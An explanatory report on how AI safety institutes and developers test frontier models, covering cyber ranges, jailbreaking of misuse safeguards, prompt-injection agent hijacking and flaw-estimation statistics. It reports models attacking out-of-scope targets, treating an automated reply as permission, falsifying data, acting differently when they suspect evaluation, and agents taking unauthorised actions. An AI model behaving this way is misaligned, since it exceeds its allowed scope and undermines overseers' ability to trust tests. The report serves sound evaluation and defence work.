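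A result of no successes at all is easy to misread. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* separate attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 0 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. With 0 in 100, it could be as high as about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit well for 100 attempts but gives a slightly high figure for 10. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who sees ten failures therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who also makes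 ten attempts would succeed.

Testers can also spread their attempts over many tasks. The private evaluator Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the "Elite" category. This kind of test measures the range of a model's abilities, while running one long attack ten times measures how reliably the model can complete it.

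### What a model does without being asked

A capable model may also use its skills in ways nobody requested. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before its release in September 2026, with the cyber classifiers off. The institute gave the model a hard hacking challenge to see whether it would stick to its assigned target or attack outside software that might help it. In the simulated scenario, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models made up the response to every action, so the model could not reach a real network.

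GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both older OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

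The result depended heavily on the instructions. In figures that OpenAI published on release day, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% intervals, about 9% to 15% and about 0.05% to 1.4%, leave little doubt that the rates differ.

Those 60 runs come to 12%, well below the 29.2% that UK AISI published on 28 September. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the earlier figures, so it may have changed the set-up in between. Both figures measure how often the model attacked in a particular simulation, and neither is a good estimate of how often it would attack in actual use.

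It is also unclear how much the model's behaviour depended on recognising the simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in them. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of real danger. But UK AISI had good reason not to dismiss the result, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone out of scope.

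A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Running the test more times would not have helped, because the model could have recognised those runs too.

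### A harder network

By late 2026 UK AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no weaknesses planted by its designers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. UK AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

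Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By the same arithmetic as for ten failures, 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to conclude that the true success rate is probably at least 78% on this network and under these conditions.

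In every run, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems directly from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. UK AISI had meant them to break through the outer computers first, so the perfect record does not show whether they would have managed that step. The institute plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

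The range was also easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and the testers had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they did not work well in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

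UK AISI nevertheless treats its results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve them. That is reasonable for the models' skill on this network, but they might do worse on a real one, where a defender could notice them within the first hour.

The table lists the main UK AISI tests from 2026, with what the institute and OpenAI have disclosed about timing and safeguards.

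| Model and test | Before release? | Safeguards off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (April) | Yes | Unclear | Finished 3 of 10 |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones (May) | Unclear | Unclear | Finished 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (May) | Unclear | Unclear | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, unrequested attacks (September) | Yes | Cyber classifiers | Attacked in 29.2% of runs |
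| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy (December) | Yes | Cyber safeguards | Finished 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy (December) | Unclear | Cyber safeguards | Finished 11 of 11 completed |

### Tests done in days

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It could read the model's reasoning and do large numbers of runs on only two of those days.

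A few days is not long for the hardest tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. In four days, one copy of the network has time for about six runs at the faster pace but only two at the slower one. To get 100 runs from the slower model, the institute would need about 50 copies running side by side. Using the model for 100 runs would cost around $43,000, at a median of $429 per successful run, which is a tiny part of the institute's yearly budget. Setting up that many networks and checking what happened in them would probably be harder than paying for the model.

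A short testing window is therefore better suited to showing that a model can do something dangerous than to showing that it can't. One genuine success is enough to show that it can, and testers may see one on the first day. To show that a model can't do it, or does it very rarely, they need many failed attempts and good reason to think that they drew out its full ability. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps with part of this problem. It stops tasks whose estimates are already precise or stable and keeps running those whose results are still uncertain.

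Running more tests does not make up for having too little time to investigate a surprising result. By the day GPT-6 Astra was released, UK AISI had found that the model carried out attacks it had not been asked to, but was still trying to work out how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected this behaviour. When UK AISI published its own account 25 days later, simulation awareness was still the main limitation it reported.

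## Joint red-teaming of safeguards against misuse

The institutes sometimes get months to attack a model's safeguards, compared with the few days they may get to test its abilities. In 2025 UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August, while the company launched two products. This gave the testers time to report a weakness, wait for a fix and attack again.

### The cycle of attack and repair

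The developer first gives the testers a prototype of its safeguards. The testers look for ways to get forbidden answers and report the ones that work. The developer's engineers change the system, and the testers attack the new version.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which four UK AISI testers tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually answered. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said companies try to fix such problems and report back.

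A single test just before launch can reveal a weakness like this, but the engineers fix it afterwards, when the testers may have left. If the engineers train a classifier on the messages that got through, it may block those messages but miss the same trick in French. Testers who get the new version can try French within minutes. They may also find a second weakness that they had no reason to look for while an easier one was available.

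In April 2026, UK AISI was unable to confirm that OpenAI had fixed the weakness it found in GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final set-up. The company says the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it does not show whether UK AISI's attack, or a close variant, would still have worked.

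Over several months of repeated testing, a developer may get very good at stopping one team's favourite attacks without getting much better at stopping anyone else's. A new team can check for this. The cycle of testing and fixing also works only when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

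### OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. As a precaution, it applied the safeguards that its own rules require for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that this product could do so.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biological requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a slower monitoring model, which reasons about whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for accounts to ban. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology content. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard examples, some of which an earlier version had misclassified. An attacker who gets past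 the monitor still has to overcome the model's training to refuse, and may later be banned.

The first rounds of government testing used an older model, OpenAI o3, with an earlier version of these protections. CAISI and UK AISI both received prototypes. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system for further testing, so the testers had apparently not yet attacked the fully patched version when OpenAI published the card on launch day.

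The work continued until GPT-5's release in August. By then UK AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI responded with three kinds of fix.

UK AISI found configuration weaknesses that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have helped, because the content never reached them. The testers found these gaps because they attacked the whole product as a user would encounter it, not just the model.

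**Policy enforcement.** Other reports led OpenAI to correct how its systems enforced its rules. The company gives no example, but one such fault could be that a monitor correctly labels an answer as dangerous but the surrounding software fails to block it.

OpenAI trained its classifiers further in areas where they had done badly. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the results.

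An engineering fix can close a gap completely, at least until someone changes the product. Further training makes a classifier miss fewer attacks, but nobody can list all the attacks it still misses. This is one reason to keep testing after the reported weaknesses have been fixed.

OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but a criminal who triggered as many flags would probably be banned before finishing the attack.

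OpenAI tested that last claim on a small scale by sending two days of traffic from its red-teaming through the process for banning users. Every red-teamer active on those days ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. The test shows that the process can catch persistent attackers. It is weaker evidence that the process would catch a criminal who spreads the work over many accounts, although OpenAI says it also has measures against that.

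The company acknowledged that someone might still discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk small enough because such attacks were hard to find, it could ban people who tried, and it had a team ready to fix weaknesses quickly.

### Patching and redesigning Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are smaller models that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules on what is allowed and forbidden. Anthropic uses a language model to turn these rules into many example conversations, then trains the classifiers on them. If Anthropic discovers a new danger, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

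In the first version of the system, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reports that they found weaknesses before and after release. Some involved *prompt injection* (hiding instructions in text to mislead a model), and others involved disguising harmful content. The testers also built software that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

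Anthropic patched the prompt-injection weaknesses. But when the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its usual detection methods, the company restructured its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this decision to the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic says it wanted to address the whole class of weakness that the jailbreak belonged to.

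A patch stops a known attack and perhaps some similar ones. Engineers can often make one quickly, but an attacker who disguises the attack differently may get through again. A redesign removes something that all the attacks in a class depend on. For instance, a classifier that sees only Claude's answer may miss a harmful answer that looks harmless by itself. Attackers can exploit this with any number of disguises, and engineers might never finish training the classifier to spot each one. If the classifier can also read the user's question, many of those disguises stop working at once. A redesign takes more work than a patch, and the new system may cost more to run.

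Anthropic did not say exactly what it changed. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a redesign of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They thank both institutes for attacking various versions of the system, so the institutes' findings probably influenced the new design.

### The 2026 classifiers

The first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of Claude's answer together with the conversation that led to it. It resisted attacks better than the old pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute. Anthropic then had a low-compute classifier check every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

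The first check in the final version is a *probe*, a small calculation on numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier. The whole system needed 3.5% as much computing as the old pair.

Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers who could get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A weakness counted as *high-risk* if one attack drew out answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The table gives the results for each design.

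| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per million attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this was the strongest of the four designs, but the counts only weakly support that conclusion. If the final system were as weak as the old pair and every attempt had the same chance of success, the final system would still have one or none of the 14 weaknesses found across both sets of attempts about 15% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, since one person may send thousands of variations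 on the same idea.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on a strict definition. Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, and the high-risk weakness in the final system would meet that definition. They report no universal jailbreak because no attack worked on all eight questions.

These figures come from the reward programme, not from the government tests. Experts outside the programme, whom Cunningham and colleagues do not name, did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort. A zero in the last column therefore means only that nobody seeking the reward succeeded.

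A safeguard could stop every attack by blocking every conversation, so how often it wrongly flags ordinary users also matters. When Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published classifiers. The improvement in resistance evidently did not come just from blocking more people.

In February 2026, a month after the new design became public, the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

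### Effort as a measure of strength

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All of these systems would fail a test of whether the institute could break them, so such a test could not show which were better protected. A system with no known jailbreak would not necessarily be safe either, because the testers might have found one with a little more time.

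UK AISI therefore measures how much expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The table lists published figures from the institute, OpenAI and a December 2025 talk by Davies.

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
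| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The testers used an already public attack on the earlier of the two leading systems, but had to invent a new one for the later system. Many people can copy a method from a website, but few have the skill and patience to spend a working day developing one. A longer search also gives the developer more chances to notice and ban the attacker.

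Safeguards that delay misuse are useful even if they all eventually fail, because hospitals can update their software and governments can tighten checks on dangerous biological materials before misuse becomes easy. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can use it in minutes, however long it took to find. The strength of a safeguard therefore also depends on how quickly the developer learns of a jailbreak and fixes the weakness.

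The difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours is about 40-fold. The UK government presented it as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it was, because the figure compares two systems on biological misuse. UK AISI reports much more limited progress for some systems and for other kinds of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

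The 40-fold figure also seems to rest on one timing for each system, which would make it very imprecise. If testers found jailbreaks purely by luck, with the same chance of success every minute, two equally strong systems would show a gap of at least 40-fold about 5% of the time. The true difference behind a 40-fold gap could plausibly be anything from almost none to more than 1,500-fold. This model is too simple, since the testers already knew the first attack, but it suggests that the second system really was harder to break and that the exact figure deserves little weight.

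Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. His testers have become more skilled, so a safeguard that took them seven hours to break in 2025 might take them less time now. That would make progress in safeguards look smaller than it was. Deeper access also makes testers faster, so a fair comparison would have to give them the same access to every system.

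The GPT-5.5 result is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Six hours is slightly less than the seven-hour figure, but the misuse was hacking, and UK AISI had usually found safeguards much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. The result may therefore reflect an improvement in defences against hacking. Checking this would require a timing for an earlier OpenAI model on the same requests.

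Hours of human work are also a less useful measure of effort when computers do much of the searching. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, equal to about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, released in 2026. A more complete measure would count computing, messages and flags as well as the expert's time.

An attack may get an answer past the safeguards without giving the attacker much real help if it makes the model much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguise attacks on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. UK AISI says its own universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

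Developers also publish refusal rates on fixed sets of attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a real attacker can keep changing the attack until it works, and refusal rates don't measure how long that would take.

### How much the government testing contributed

The safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly improved, but it is harder to say how much the institutes' work contributed and how much the improvement would hinder a real criminal.

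One problem is that the testers had deep access, which criminals lack. OpenAI replies that even with this access, UK AISI eventually found universal attacks hard to develop. Anthropic adds that documentation let testers concentrate on the most promising areas. Most criminals would therefore probably need longer than UK AISI did to find an attack. But repairing a weakness does less to prevent misuse if no criminal would have found it, and neither company has said how many of the reported weaknesses an ordinary user could have discovered.

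Most of the detail comes from the companies. When they published their accounts in September 2025, the AI Security Institute put out a short note referring readers to those accounts. The institute has since said that its biological red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but not how many each company fixed. CAISI's opinion can also reach the public second-hand. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 were "extraordinarily strong".

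OpenAI says it leaves out some details because attackers could use them. That is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why the companies could not publish how long each attack took to find or how many fixes failed when retested.

Some outside evidence supports the companies' account. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and security, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so the improvement probably did not come from models simply getting smarter. The institute credits the companies' investment in defences, including finding and repairing universal jailbreaks.

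But people outside government were making those efforts too. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent, it worked with 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, who made 179 submissions for review. Sixteen of these exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The research organisation FAR.AI spent another 40 hours testing the product and found three attacks that got past some of the layers but not all. OpenAI's engineers were also improving the safeguards at the same time, and there is no similar product from the same months, developed without government testers, for comparison.

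A developer could still get a better estimate by saving each version of its safeguards and having new testers attack the versions from just before and just after each repair prompted by the institutes, without telling them which version they had. If the later versions took much longer to break, the repairs worked. The developer could also check how many of the weaknesses the institutes found appeared in reports from its own staff, FAR.AI and bug bounty participants, to see whether the institutes had found anything it would otherwise have missed.

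## Flaws that outside testers find and developers miss

In July 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI and the testers it had hired had apparently missed. The product can browse the web, run programs and use websites where its user is logged in. According to OpenAI, under certain circumstances a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session and posed as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

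### Two flaws that looked harmless

CAISI initially thought nobody could exploit the vulnerabilities because of the product's other protections. Its testers then combined the vulnerabilities with *agent hijacking*, a kind of prompt injection that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This can work because agents receive the user's request and the text they read as one stream, and may follow instructions in either. The full attack worked about half the time.

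CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, but does not mention a retest by CAISI.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws useless. According to OpenAI's own post, CAISI made that judgement, and the post is probably more reliable because CyberScoop was summarising it. If OpenAI's engineers had already known of the flaws, CAISI would have corrected their misjudgement rather than found something new.

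CAISI had early access but did not catch these flaws before release, because it attacked the product only after launch. OpenAI launched it on 17 July and says the collaboration took place that month, so customers may have used a vulnerable product for up to two weeks. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else discovered the attack in that time.

OpenAI had looked for similar attacks before launch. Its staff and several cybersecurity firms tested the product with hidden instructions, focusing on ones that could steal data. OpenAI also tested the model without most of its surrounding protections. On a set of difficult cases, the model resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information and send it out, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. The company therefore knew that attackers could hijack the model, and relied on monitors, network restrictions and requests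 for the user's confirmation to limit the damage. CAISI got past several of these protections using ordinary software flaws.

### What outsiders bring

The ChatGPT Agent attack required expertise in both software security and language models, and CAISI's team had both. A security specialist working alone could have found the two software flaws and stopped there, because nobody seemed able to reach them. A language model specialist working alone could have hijacked the agent without realising how much more those flaws would let an attacker do. Large developers also employ both kinds of specialist and could copy this advantage by putting them on one team.

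Developers cannot replicate government testers' access to classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which questions would actually help someone build a bomb, but it cannot tell an AI company most of what it knows. NNSA staff began working with Anthropic in April 2024 and spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about making nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

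Testing the classifier was hard because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and raising no false alarms.

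Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more, and the test included relatively few harmless prompts that could trigger one. If there were 300 prompts, for example, about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms among 80 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, far too high for a service with millions of users. On real traffic the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but another system that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

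Anthropic does not describe what the NNSA's testers got Claude to reveal, so the case is good evidence that government knowledge can help build a safeguard but weaker evidence that the testers found a flaw. The arrangement also depends on politics. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026. In a trade newsletter article, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) asked what this meant for the nuclear work. It is unclear whether the testing continued.

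Government testers also have no stake in the launch date. An engineer who finds a flaw the day before a launch has a reason to hope nobody can exploit it. CAISI's team had no such reason and could keep working on two flaws that looked useless. Outsiders can publish results that a developer might prefer not to disclose. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). The disclosure was awkward for the institute too, because it had given the agents internet access.

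However, the institutes depend on the developers' goodwill. NIST also lists resisting burdensome foreign regulation among CAISI's tasks, and that duty might make CAISI reluctant to embarrass an American company.

### CAISI's research on agent hijacking

Outsiders may also make different assumptions about what an attack will look like. CAISI showed how much this can matter in an experiment on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on sale. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the experiment, which used AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task, such as dealing with email, comes across text with instructions to do something harmful.

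The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings, including a bank, although they were not designed for those.

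A developer that relied on the known attacks would have thought its agent was fairly safe. But the experiment compared old attacks with new ones, not outside testers with the developer's own. Anthropic's red team might have written equally good attacks if it had started over.

CAISI also measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when CAISI tried each one once and 80% when it tried each one 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would almost certainly have been enough, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked quickly. A developer needs to know which ones worked. Getting the agent to run a malicious program, for example, was easy and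 dangerous.

CAISI had added that task to AgentDojo, along with bulk data theft and personalised phishing emails, and it published its improvements for others to use. In January 2026, NIST cited the hijacking research in a Federal Register (2026) notice on the security of AI agents.

A later project, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, involved many more attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of both institutes, analysed the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they usually had to get the agent to do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

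Participants hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to trigger, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A tester with little time might therefore do best to attack the most resistant model first and then try the same attacks on the others.

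### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and count the tags. If most of the second batch have tags, the lake probably holds few untagged fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have used the same method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

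To apply it to an AI product, suppose the developer finds 20 flaws and outside testers, working separately, find 12. Six flaws are on both lists. The outsiders found 6 of the developer's 20, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the flaws in the product, their 12 are 30% of the total, which must be 40:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{developer's flaws} \times \text{outsiders' flaws}}{\text{shared flaws}} = \frac{20 \times 12}{6} = 40$$

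Together the two teams found 26 different flaws (20 plus 12, minus the six that both found), which leaves an estimated 14 that neither found. When the numbers are this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If the teams had shared four flaws instead of six, the estimate would be 32, and if they had shared eight, it would be 6.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. For example, a product might have 100 flaws, 10 of them so obvious that both teams always find them. If each team also finds a random tenth of the other 90, each has 19 flaws, and they share about 11. The formula then gives a total of about 33, which suggests that only 6 remain undiscovered, when 73 do. This could badly mislead a developer, because the remaining flaws would be the ones that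 took the most skill to find.

The estimate is too high when the teams search in different ways. A product might have 40 flaws in its model and 40 in its ordinary software. If the developer finds 30 of the model flaws and 10 of the software flaws, while the outsiders find 10 and 30, both teams would find about 15 of the same flaws by chance. The formula would then give a total of 107 instead of 80. Teams with different skills are worth having because they search differently, but this also makes it harder to estimate how many flaws remain.

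Developers also tend to fix the flaws they know about before outsiders arrive. The outsiders cannot find those flaws, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way around this in ordinary software, where one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see whether another team finds them. An AI developer could do the same with a saved copy of its product instead of the one customers use. It could also plant flaws and count how many the testers find, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Results from either method go out of date quickly if engineers keep changing the product.

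It can also be hard to decide whether two findings are the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the fish method for *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, partly because different crashes may have the same cause. Attacks written in ordinary language have this problem too. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, so two attacks that differed by one word would still have counted separately. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in step with the number of attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of wordings that worked. Testers would therefore have to count the underlying weaknesses instead, which takes judgement.

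No developer appears to publish the overlap, meaning the number of flaws that both its own testers and outside testers found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the calculation needs this number and the number of defects that each inspector alone found. OpenAI reported two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent but not how many of CAISI's findings it already knew about. If a developer reports only the flaws that were new to it, the overlap appears to be zero and the formula has no answer. Publishing the three numbers would give attackers almost no help.

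### Private evaluators and bug bounties

Some private evaluators have deep specialist knowledge. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT Agent before its release, and two of SecureBio's virologists spent about 10 hours trying to get dangerous answers from it. In one simulated task, SecureBio found that the agent could partly bypass an established control on access to pathogens. The agent apparently changed during testing, giving quick answers where it had previously done long research, which lowered some of its scores.

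The cybersecurity firms that tested ChatGPT Agent knew about both software flaws and hidden instructions, so with a broader assignment they might plausibly have found the two vulnerabilities that CAISI found. OpenAI had them focus on data theft and does not say whether they could examine the surrounding software, or for how long. In the NNSA case, however, a private company could not legally have given Anthropic a list based on nuclear secrets without the government's approval.

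A bug bounty rewards only the flaws its rules cover, so it can miss serious ones. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it ran a bounty for universal biological jailbreaks, open to researchers it had selected. The serious vulnerabilities that CAISI found would not have qualified for a reward.

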